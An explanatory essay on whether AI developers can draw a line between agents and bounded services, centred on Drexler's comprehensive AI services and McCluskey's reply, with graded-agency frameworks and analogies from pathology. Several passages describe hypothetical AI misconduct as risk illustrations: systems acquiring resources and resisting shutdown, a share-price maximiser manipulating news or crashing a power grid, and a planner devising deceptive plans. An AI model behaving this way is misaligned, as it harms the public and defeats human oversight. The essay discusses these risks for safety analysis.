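# Whether AI developers can draw a clear line between agents and non-agents

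## The dispute and the terms it turns on

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is, roughly, a system that chooses its actions because of what they will lead to. A program that searches for the chess move most likely to win seems to be an agent, while one that underlines misspelt words does not. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, because a system that works towards a distant goal may have reason to gather resources or to keep people from switching it off. A system that only answers requests has far less reason to do either. Some safety researchers have therefore hoped that developers could get the benefits of AI mostly from non-agents, which would require developers to be able to tell the two apart.

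### The 2019 exchange

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI could surpass human ability in every area as a collection of bounded services, without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. But he conceded that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" (CAI is comprehensive AI, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). Peter McCluskey was more hopeful in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a largely favourable review on his blog. He accepted that it might be impossible to explain a bright line to laymen, but had a strong intuition that machine-learning developers could make it clear among themselves "well enough to agree on how to classify the cases that matter".

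Drexler's sentence closes a chapter on why AGI agents offer little that services cannot. By then he has conceded that services good enough to build any AI system could also build an AGI agent. Such services make an agent easier to build, and he expects that someone will build one unless others actively prevent it. He suggests that AGI is best seen as a branch off the path that services follow. In this context, the sentence is a warning about engineering, that a developer who keeps extending safe services could end up with a dangerous agent without taking any conspicuous step.

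He returns to the point two chapters later, while discussing interacting services that begin to behave like an agent although nobody intended it. He says there is no bright line "between agents and non-agents", or between rational maximising and the reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. He concludes that engineers should study how to design stable and transparent systems, and should also study agents so they can recognise agent-like behaviour if it appears.

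These are different claims. The earlier sentence combines two distinctions, safe versus unsafe and service versus agent, though Drexler does not think they coincide. He lists harmful services, such as addictive applications, and counts stable, task-focused agents among the useful things that services can supply. The later sentence concerns only agency. McCluskey quotes both sentences as signs that Drexler is less optimistic than McCluskey is about another distinction, between narrow and broad goals. A narrow goal stops at a specific output, such as the next unit of translated text, while a broad goal covers many domains and long stretches of time. This distinction need not match the one between agents and non-agents, since a program that plans twenty steps ahead to repair one fault in one file would be an agent with a narrow goal. Some of the disagreement may arise because Drexler and McCluskey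 have different distinctions in mind.

### Comprehensive AI services

In Drexler's vocabulary, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is machine translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is done. A translator could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, because such knowledge improves translations, and still have no task beyond the passage it was given. Translation is a service because the task has limits, as do the time and resources the system may use, regardless of how intelligent the system is.

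The collection becomes comprehensive because one of its services is developing new services. AI research already divides into separate tasks, such as searching for better network designs, assembling training data and testing the result. As AI takes over more of these tasks, Drexler expects the range of services to grow until it can meet any demand a client might make. He treats the "C" in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, as equivalent to the "G" in AGI. On this account, the technology as a whole improves itself without any single system having to do so.

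An AGI agent combines the same functions in one system. It performs tasks, develops its own new abilities, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world, and outsiders cannot easily see how. Under CAIS, developers keep these functions apart. The translator that customers use is a fixed product. A separate development process gathers data from many copies of it and produces the next version, which people can test before release. Drexler's case that AGI agents add risk and little value depends heavily on this separation.

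CAIS allows for agents. Drexler calls self-driving cars agents, and they fit his model because each car delivers a journey while a central process does the learning. He presents the model both as a description of how firms build AI and as advice to keep building it that way. The lack of a clear line between agents and non-agents is a problem for the advice, because developers can follow it only if they can tell when a product has stopped being a service.

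### Three senses of "agent"

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a line that is hopeless for one may be workable for another.

The broadest meaning comes from textbooks. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In lecture slides based on the book, Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, writes the behaviour of such a thing as a function

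f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible histories of inputs and A is the set of actions. Anything with inputs and outputs has a function of this form. Russell and Norvig apply the idea to a clock, a degenerate agent whose input history is always empty. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses a pocket calculator, which on this view chooses to display 4 after someone keys in 2 + 2, and concedes that the analysis hardly helps anyone to understand calculators. Both editions state outright that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. A textbook agent therefore cannot be what Drexler and McCluskey were arguing about, because almost nothing would lie on the other side of the line.

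Economics uses a narrower meaning of "agent", the rational chooser. Its choices are consistent enough to fit one scale of value, and it always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted value on that scale. Drexler traces the model to idealised human decision-makers. The model does not specify what the chooser values or how far ahead it looks, and Drexler points out that a system that never acts meets the conditions. Textbooks define a related notion, the "rational agent", which does whatever it can expect to score best on some performance measure. That measure may exist only in the designer's head or test sheet. Russell and Norvig note that the agent need not represent its goals internally, so a system's "goal" can mean something inside the machine or the standard by which people judge it.

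Safety researchers worry mostly about systems that pursue goals. Their classic argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Drexler summarises it, capable systems with a wide range of final goals would share the same intermediate goals: to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler replies that the argument depends on goals that concern the future and have indefinite scope. He writes that systems that prove theorems or translate books may be highly intelligent without being goal-seeking agents "in the relevant sense".

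In the dispute, the word "agent" on its own has this last meaning, which contains two separate ideas. A system is an agent if it selects actions because of their consequences. It is an AGI agent if it does so across many domains, in pursuit of a broad and lasting goal, and most of the danger in Bostrom's argument comes from that breadth.

### A vague boundary, or none

Drexler's denial of a bright line is a weaker claim than it may sound, because most useful words lack one. A bright line puts every case clearly on one side or the other. "Bald" is the stock example of a word without one. Varzi (2003) notes in *Vagueness* that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but no exact number of hairs separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* presents a similar case as a paradox. A day-old baby is a child, and one more day never seems to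 turn a child into a non-child, but a person of a hundred is plainly not a child. Engineers may likewise turn a translation system into an agent by adding a little memory, then a tool, then a longer task, even if no single addition seems to make it one.

The claim that there is no boundary at all is much stronger. It would mean either that one side has no clear cases, as with the textbook agent, or that "agent" lumps together several properties that vary independently, so that systems cannot be placed in a single order and divided at some point. Drexler does not go so far. He treats translation as a clear service and a system that maximises money as a clear danger. Elsewhere in the same report, he says that no sharp and natural criterion separates neural-network techniques from symbolic ones, then uses the distinction for many pages. His position is logically compatible with McCluskey's,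 since a vague boundary can still sort every case that anyone needs to sort. They disagree about where the important cases fall.

Borderline cases also come in two sorts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most are borderline only relative to a particular way of checking. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Others are absolute, meaning no investigation would settle them because the word leaves the matter open. Better measurement might help if a chatbot is hard to classify because nobody knows what its training produced inside it. But if people know exactly how it works and still hesitate, they can only settle the case by deciding what "agent" will mean, which partly changes the subject. They would have to judge the sharper meaning by how simple and useful it is and how much of the old usage it preserves.

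### What "well enough" demands

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) observes that people get along well with the vague word "heap" until the local council charges someone with dumping a heap of sand, when a large fine may depend on what the word means. The meaning of "agent" would matter in the same way in any statute or safety standard that treated agents more strictly than other software. McCluskey wanted to use the term for such a purpose, proposing that a consortium of AI companies spread a shared view of how to stay on the safe side of the threshold between narrow and broad tasks. He also thought the threshold could serve as a warning, because if developers found they had to give systems broad goals to compete, everyone would know that the risk had risen. Drexler favoured guidelines that prescribe adherence to the services model. A line that developers cannot apply would be of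 little use to any of these schemes, and one drawn too widely would burden ordinary, harmless research.

McCluskey did not spell out what would count as "well enough", but the uses he had in mind imply four requirements.

Developers would need a line that gives clear verdicts wherever a safety decision depends on the answer. This is a more lenient standard than a bright line that sorts every case, since no safety decision depends on whether a clock is an agent. The line could still fail to serve its purpose if the products that companies most want to sell turn out to be borderline, even if it sorts everything else.

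AI developers would also need to agree with each other about which systems are agents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts, so disagreement among competent judges is evidence that a case is borderline. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case is clear, since the judges may be relying on the same examples. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser compared earlier definitions of software agents and suspected that each had grown directly out of the examples its author had in mind. They admitted that theirs had too. A convincing test of agreement would use judges who work independently and start from different kinds of system.

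The line between agents and non-agents must be stable, meaning that the same criterion still gives an answer after a system changes, and that the answer changes only when something relevant about the system has changed. Developers add memory, connect services to one another and retrain on new data, so a product that was clearly a service may be something else within months. McCluskey was unsure where to place Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, because their designers have an incentive to give them long-term goals so that they adapt better to each customer.

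Finally, nobody should be able to move a product across the line by relabelling it. A company that faces stricter rules for agents will be tempted to call its product an assistant, or to split it into harmless-looking parts. Drexler grants that combinations of services could implement behaviour as complex as a unitary AGI agent's. An inspector who examined each component separately might therefore approve them all and miss the agent they form together. This requirement is hard to reconcile with McCluskey's view that laymen may never follow the distinction. If only developers can apply it, regulators have to trust the developers' own judgement, even though developers have the most to gain from a favourable verdict.

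### Seven test cases

Any proposed line has to apply to systems that exist or are easy to imagine. These seven range from a household device to the kind of machine that McCluskey considered a clear example of a general-purpose agent.

- **A thermostat** turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, count it as an agent with preferences embedded in it, though they add that it arguably does not know them.

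- **A translation service** turns a passage in one language into a passage in another and then stops. It is Drexler's model of a safe service, however much the system knows about the world.

- **A bacterium** swims towards food by changing direction less often while the concentration of nutrients is rising. Evolution shaped the response, and no designer can report what it was for.

- **A chess engine** examines possible future positions and picks the move with the best prospects. Its goal appears to end at the edge of the board, but Drexler recalls a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990: the aim of playing the best possible chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

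- **A chatbot** replies to messages. That sounds like a bounded task, and for some chatbots it may be. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to make conversations last as long as possible, an objective that extends past any single reply.

- **A coding agent** is a language model inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. The industry calls such products agents, which settles nothing about whether they are agents in the sense that worries safety researchers.

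- **A share-price maximiser** is a general-purpose system that a developer builds to push a company's stock as high as it will go. Drexler describes a close relative, a trained system with access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit by betting against a company's shares and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

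## The view that agency comes only in degrees

Many AI researchers think that agency comes in degrees. On their view, a system has more or less of several properties, developers can increase each of them a little at a time, and no single increase turns a non-agent into an agent. Agency may be like athleticism, which is a mixture of strength, speed, stamina and coordination. Nobody expects to find the exact point at which a person becomes athletic.

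### How services shade into agents

Drexler's definition of a service limits the task, the time and the resources, but not what happens inside the system. A service can plan, and his examples include engineering design. It can also learn, since he treats learning as another capability developers can supply. He calls the services model "extraordinarily flexible". This flexibility makes the model easy for developers to follow, but it also means that very little software clearly violates it.

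Even self-improvement, which sounds like the mark of an independent agent, depends partly on how people describe the process. If a program produces better code and that code replaces the old version, people may call this self-modification, or they may say that a development service has issued a new release. Drexler points out that calling it self-modification depends on whether they find it convenient to regard the update process as internal to the system. A company that begins with the separate, tested releases he recommends could gradually move to self-modification by testing a little less each time.

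The gradual route is easiest to see when services combine. Drexler lists several predictive models that could serve as building blocks. One of them takes a state of the world, s, and an action, a, and returns the likely outcome, P(s, a). Another takes an outcome and returns the approval that people would give it, V. Each is a fixed function that gives its answer and stops, much as a translator does. A developer can then write a short loop that tries every available action and carries out the one with the highest value of

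V(P(s, a))

The loop selects actions because of their consequences, so the combined system is an agent even though none of its parts is. In Drexler's harmless example, a car drives to a destination its user chose, with help from models that predict which outcomes people would disapprove of. The developer can make such a system look two steps ahead, then twenty, then as many as the computer can handle, by feeding each predicted outcome back in as the next state. No number of steps stands out as the point where agency begins.

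Drexler does not think every collection of services is an agent. The services may compete or criticise each other, and a client who distrusts one can turn to its rival, which would be impossible if they formed a single entity. But he worries that agent-like behaviour could arise unintentionally, and evolution offers a precedent, since it produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine and researchers to learn to recognise them, but he does not say what conditions produce them. His case for gradualness therefore rests partly on not knowing these conditions, since some arrangements of services might become agents abruptly, at a threshold nobody has found yet.

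### After language models

In 2023 Drexler compared each chapter of his report with the large language models that had appeared since. He thought its general picture had held up, but he conceded two points that make the boundary harder to find. He had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, write code and give advice. He also thought general agentic systems might be easier to build than he had supposed. In his view a language model could be intelligent without having goals, yet a prompt could lead it to play an AI with a modest task or one with plans for world conquest. If so, the same trained network may be a service in one conversation and something closer to an agent in the next, and nobody could classify it by examining the network alone.

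Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), an essay that draws together two years of his articles. Companies were by then widely selling "agentic" products, and he argues that the workflows in these products organise task-focused behaviour rather than autonomous pursuit of goals. He accepts that AI systems can represent goals, reason about them and behave in goal-directed ways, but he regards these as capabilities that a system applies to tasks, whereas in animals the drive to survive shapes everything else. He contrasts creatures with tools and also allows for "something more than a tool, yet not a creature".

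This changes the question from whether a system pursues goals to how deeply its goals organise it, and Drexler again allows for intermediate cases. His main evidence is that developers optimise models to perform tasks, not to survive. This is a good reason to doubt that creature-like AI will appear by default, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether goal-directed behaviour learned for tasks has become something more lasting.

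The two vocabularies can describe the same software. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, part of a newsletter that also summarises Drexler's essay, Clark describes setting several research agents to work before a dawn hike. By the end of the hike, the agents had produced reports that Clark thought would each have taken a person about a week. Clark calls the agents minds and colleagues. On Drexler's definition, they performed a service, because each had a bounded task, delivered a report to a client and stopped.

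### From translator to share-price maximiser

A developer could turn the translation service into the share-price maximiser through a series of ordinary updates. Suppose the client is a listed company that wants its press releases and financial statements translated.

1. The service receives a document, returns a translation and keeps nothing.
2. The developer adds a memory, so that the service can reuse the client's preferred terms and avoid phrases that the client has rejected.
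3. The service gains access to the client's files and starts translating whatever foreign investors seem likely to want, without waiting for a request.
4. It chooses its own subtasks. It looks up terminology, asks staff about ambiguous sentences and sends legal passages to a specialised service.
5. It drafts several versions of each release and keeps the one that a model of investors' reactions scores highest.
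6. Its horizon grows from the reaction to one release to the share price over a quarter, and then over several years. It may now delay a translation because the news will do more good next month.
7. The developer lets it write announcements of its own, place trades and hire other services, as long as the price goes up.

People will disagree about when this system became an agent. Those who associate agency with initiative will choose the third step, and those who associate it with planning will choose the fourth. The fifth seems right if an agent is a system that selects actions for their predicted results. But the original translator might already have drafted several versions and kept the one that a quality model scored highest. In that case, it was selecting outputs by their predicted results from the beginning, and the fifth step only changed the desired result from a good text to a pleased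 investor. Those who mainly care about danger will choose the sixth or seventh step.

On the graded view, each of these answers is right about one property, and there is no further fact for them to be right about. That seems correct, but the example does not show that all the steps matter equally. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe possible "phase shifts" when developers add tools, memory or reasoning to a model. Memory lets a system sustain a sequence of actions over time, and reasoning helps it get around obstacles without human guidance. A change that takes an afternoon to program may therefore greatly affect behaviour. The example is compatible with McCluskey's hope, because he needs developers to agree only about the steps that matter.

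### Lists of properties

If agency comes in degrees, somebody has to say what it is degrees of. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four properties that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the extent to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
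- directness of impact, the extent to which it affects the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the extent to which it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the extent to which its decisions depend on one another over time or involve predictions about the distant future

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant.

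Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues took a similar view in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI. They found "no clear line" between agents and systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They measure "agenticness" by the complexity of a system's goals and environment, and by its ability to adapt to surprises and work without supervision. These criteria only partly overlap with those of Chan and colleagues. For example, a program that plays every board game well scores higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, although neither has any direct impact outside its games.

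In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues identify three clusters of factors that existing definitions have in common. Two clusters, one covering a system's environment and goals and the other the amount of supervision it needs, resemble the earlier lists. The third covers how the system is built. Systems count as more agentic if they use tools, divide a task into subgoals or let a language model decide what the program does next. A developer can check these features by reading the code, but they are only indirect evidence of what the system will do. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, includes another attribute, the ability to coordinate with other agents. Researchers broadly agree that agency comes in degrees, but they have not settled on which properties determine the degree.

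### Why several dimensions give no single ranking

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the most detailed scheme, rating systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and they adapt its levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so a small effect on the physical world can score the same as total control of a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals that the system breaks into many subgoals and has to balance. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

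They then score four real systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
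| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude 3.5 outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car outranks AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no ranking. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are one such pair, because AlphaGo acts more independently, while ChatGPT-3.5 has more influence on the world, handles more complicated goals and covers more subjects. This directly affects two of the test cases, since AlphaGo closely resembles the chess engine and ChatGPT-3.5 is a chatbot.

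Adding up the scores would produce a ranking, but only after someone decided how much each dimension counts. If autonomy counts w times as much as each of the others, AlphaGo scores 3w + 4 and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2w + 8. ChatGPT-3.5 is then more agentic when w is below 4, and AlphaGo is more agentic when w is above 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose no weights, and facts about the two systems don't determine them. Adding the scores also assumes too much, because the levels only put systems in order, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

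This is a more serious problem for a bright line than the vagueness of a word like "bald", because there may be no single ranking of systems to divide. It matters less in practice if the dimensions tend to rise together. Between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5, every dimension except generality rose, and generality stayed level. If most commercial products develop like that, a rough ranking will emerge anyway. But four systems are too few to tell, and the scores are judgements rather than measurements.

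Measuring only one property makes it easy to rank systems on a single scale. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control a model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between two paths written by a programmer. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

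The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also has five levels, but bases them on whether the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model with the same tools could be at any of these levels, because the developer decides how often it must consult the user. The essay treats autonomy as separate from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Each scale gives a clear order, but the two can rank the same pair of products differently.

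### Clear ends and stipulated cut-offs

Agency can come in degrees and still have a clear lower limit, as it does in several graded accounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that an entity is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment. Although Chan and colleagues refuse a binary definition, they write that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they operate only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. These accounts do not draw a line near the difficult cases, but they contradict the idea that everything is an agent to some extent.

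A regulator could also set a usable cut-off without ranking systems on a single scale. It could set a minimum on each dimension and demand extra safeguards for any system with at least level 3 autonomy, level 3 efficacy and level 4 goal complexity. That rule would cover Claude 3.5 with tools and the Waymo car and leave out AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5. Nobody would have to decide whether the car is more of an agent than Claude 3.5.

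The law similarly sets an age of majority, although people mature gradually. This rule works because age is a single quantity that is easy to check and hard to change. Agency scores lack all three advantages. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay emphasises that autonomy is a design decision. A company could therefore bring its product below a threshold by adding a confirmation button, even if most users press it without reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model's agency profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. A cut-off would therefore apply to a particular deployment, and a customer could raise it above the threshold by connecting the model to a bank account.

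A stipulated cut-off also makes the word "agent" much less informative. Safety researchers want to know whether a system is an agent because they expect agents to behave differently, for instance by resisting attempts to switch them off. If "agent" only means a system above certain scores, then calling a system an agent predicts nothing beyond what the scores already predicted. Two products on either side of the threshold may be almost identical, yet the rule will treat them differently. That may be tolerable in a regulation, but the threshold would be a poor basis for assuming that everything below it is safe.

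### Whether strong services stay bounded

Cut-offs are useful only if developers can build valuable products that stay below them. Drexler expected competition to help, because unneeded capacity costs money. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will not have spare resources for plotting.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He doubted that complex work divides neatly, since even writing an essay about someone's ideas required him to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. A service that coordinated many others would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over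 very long periods. Companies would also want to remove slow human managers, and might end up giving the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this last possibility was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that a service can have broad understanding and still be bounded, as translation shows, and that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. He expected people to keep making the important strategic decisions for some time, much as drivers follow a navigation app but check that it isn't leading them onto a closed road. Ngo asked whether a service would seize extra resources if that helped with its task. Shah said it would, but he hoped that a service with a short enough time limit would be unable to seize and use very much.

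Wei Dai, a third participant in the debate, exposed a weak point in Shah's position. Shah had suggested splitting a long-term task between a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that carries out the next step. Both would be bounded, and he thought the combination would not try to acquire power. Dai asked why an hour's thought could not produce a plan that involved deceiving people or worse. Shah conceded that it could. The dangerous aims would then be in the plan, not in the planner or the executor, and he thought this would be easier to deal with but could not say exactly why.

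Ngo and Shah agreed that the dispute depended largely on how well large tasks divide into smaller ones. Shah expected tightly integrated systems to replace collections of services eventually, as data and computing power grew, so his answer supports Drexler less than it first appears. Drexler's 2023 concessions also favour Ngo on integration, since a single language model performs many services. Integration alone does not settle whether such systems acquire long-term goals. But the planner and executor show that time limits on the parts are not enough to keep the whole system on the safe side of a line.

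### The seven cases

The graded view gives clear results for the extremes among the seven test cases. The translation service has one task, waits for a request and affects the world only through people who read its output, so it has very little agency. The share-price maximiser scores high on every list, because it chooses its own methods, acts directly, plans for years ahead and works in any field that affects the price.

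The thermostat should also be near the bottom, and it is on goals and generality. But it acts on a physical room without human help, and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, even a minor effect in a physical environment scores a 3, the same as Claude 3.5 with tools. They present the scale as a rough guide, and the thermostat is a good reason to treat it as one. The bacterium acts directly on its surroundings and has a very simple aim, if any, but Chan and colleagues intend their account only for algorithmic systems. Some of the properties they list refer to what a designer specified or trained, which is hard to apply to an organism nobody designed.

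The chess engine has more autonomy than the chatbot but less generality, so this view doesn't rank either as more of an agent than the other. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations, as XiaoIce was, probably deserves a higher score for planning than one that treats each message separately. The coding agent scores fairly high on most lists, though its exact position depends on how people set it up. On the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, it is at least a multi-step agent, and it reaches the top if it can write and run code beyond the limits its developers set. On the Knight First Amendment Institute scale, it could be at the bottom or the top, depending on whether the user directs each step or only watches.

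## The view that developers can recognise agents without a definition

People often agree on how to apply a category they cannot define. If AI developers can do this with agents, they may not need a sharp boundary to classify the systems that matter.

### McCluskey's case

In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey distinguished narrow goals from broad ones and thought there were plenty of clear cases. Software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state was at one end, and the share-price maximiser was at the other. He wrote that the difference looked as if it could become "a fairly rigorous distinction", but he was dissatisfied with the available descriptions and wanted better names for the two kinds of goal. He expected someone to find a good definition but did not claim to have one.

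He also acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that some narrow software has to remember things, and memory makes it harder to tell whether the software's goal is still narrow. A program that returns to its earlier state after every command has nowhere of its own to keep a plan, but a translation program that stores a client's preferred terms has somewhere to keep one, even if it only ever stores vocabulary. A developer would have to check what the memory holds and how the program uses it. Most useful products need some memory, so this problem is common.

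McCluskey relies on developers to deal with such cases, and he offers no argument for this beyond his strong intuition. He predicts that they will be able to explain the line between agents and non-agents to each other, which would give them something close to a working definition. Even if they can't explain it, he could still be right to rely on them, as long as they can recognise agents by skill. But relying on that skill would require better evidence that their judgments are right, because nobody can check reasoning that the developers can't describe.

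He expected machine-learning researchers to find a safe way of using AI services, but thought the approach was far from "idiot-proof" without significant trial and error. He was only about 50% confident that the services model plus ordinary vigilance would avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

### The pizza company

McCluskey came closer to a definition in *Agenty AGI* (2022), a later post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He calls software "more agenty" the broader its goals are in subject matter and time, whereas a service follows its existing procedures to deliver a particular output. He attributes this distinction to Drexler and emphasises that it depends on a system's goals, regardless of how much the system knows. An AI that cared only about arithmetic would have no reason to care about the physical world, however intelligent it was, because rearranging atoms cannot change the laws of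 arithmetic. McCluskey admits that he does not know how an AI could run a company without caring about the physical world.

Two systems can do the same job with very different goals. High-frequency trading is too fast for a human to approve each order, so a firm might tell an AI to maximise its returns over a long period. McCluskey suggests safer designs that he expects would usually earn as much. The developers could complete all the learning and strategic decisions before deployment, or build an AI whose goals concern only the next number it outputs. Someone who saw only the trades might be unable to tell either design from one that maximises long-term returns, which is a good reason to ask the developers.

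McCluskey then applies the distinction to an imaginary company, Peter's Paleo Pizza. At first the owner makes every strategic decision and the cooks follow his recipe exactly. He can keep this up until he has a few hundred employees, though by then micromanagement takes most of his attention. With thousands of employees, he has to delegate. He stops giving detailed instructions about whom to hire and asks the staff to balance goals such as making the food tasty and making it healthy. McCluskey considers this larger company "at least weakly agenty". He would let it spend no more than a few percent of its resources on long-term development, and even then it stretches what he would call a service. To expand further, the owner gives up managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that maximise the discounted value of their future profits. McCluskey thinks this clearly violates the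 limits that Drexler wants on safe services.

The small pizzeria and the investment portfolio are easy to classify, but the large company is not. It is also the example most like what customers want from AI, because the owner delegates to stop supervising every decision. The phrase "more agenty" also implies that agency comes in degrees. By 2022, McCluskey's position was closer to this graded view than his 2019 review suggests, although he still expected the gradations to be useful for sorting systems.

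### Skill without rules

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. For example, someone can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. On this account, developers' inability to define an agent would be weak evidence that they cannot recognise one.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests why the word "agent" may have no definition. Board games, card games and ball games share no single feature that makes them all games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Agents may resemble one another in the same way. A self-driving car and a coding agent both work unsupervised, and a coding agent and a chess engine both try out alternatives, but the car and the chess engine have less in common.

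Expertise may change what people see. *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, a philosophy paper, discusses the idea that learning to tell pine trees from deciduous trees changes how a person perceives pines. An experienced developer might similarly look at code that runs a language model in a loop and sense that it will behave like an agent before they can say why.

Such accounts show that people can recognise things reliably without a definition, but not how reliably. Pathologists have measured their own reliability at classifying breast tissue under a microscope, which takes a trained eye even though they have written criteria. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, describes an American study by Elmore and colleagues with 115 pathologists and 240 breast lesions. The pathologists classified each lesion they saw as benign, atypia (abnormal-looking cells that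 are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. Overall agreement was 75.3%. The rate of misclassification as DCIS was 2.22% for ordinary benign lesions and 17.1% for lesions with atypia.

Agreement is much higher on simpler questions. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists examining tissue from breast cancer operations agreed 97.3% of the time on whether it contained a tumour. On borderline cases, even a single pathologist can be inconsistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who reread the same material after six months agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and only 53% of cases of atypia.

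McCluskey expected developers to explain the line to each other, and pathologists have tried something similar. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists judged whether atypia was present in ten cases chosen for their difficulty. Agreement was 64.1%, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were unanimous on two cases. Some of them then met twice to discuss the slides in detail, and they became unanimous on two more. But one case still split them five to four, and in another a ten-to-three majority for atypia became a six-to-three majority against it.

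These results fit McCluskey's picture of clear cases at each end, but they are less encouraging about "the cases that matter". Borderline cases matter a great deal in pathology, since a patient whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may receive treatment she doesn't need. AI developers also start from a worse position than pathologists, who share training and a set of categories. An AI system can gain new tools or a longer memory between assessments, whereas a slide stays the same.

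### Whether developers learn from their mistakes

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuitions are reliable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert judgement, agreed in 2009 that it should be trusted only if the situation contains regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players get such feedback when they lose games, but people who predict events decades away get hardly any.

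Developers learn whether their software works from crashes, failed tests and customer complaints, but they get far less feedback about whether they were right to call it a service rather than an agent. A mistake might have no visible consequences for years, and if a product did misbehave, people could still disagree about whether it had been pursuing a goal or had malfunctioned. Developers also tend to judge a system by the goal they meant to give it, which may differ from the one it learned.

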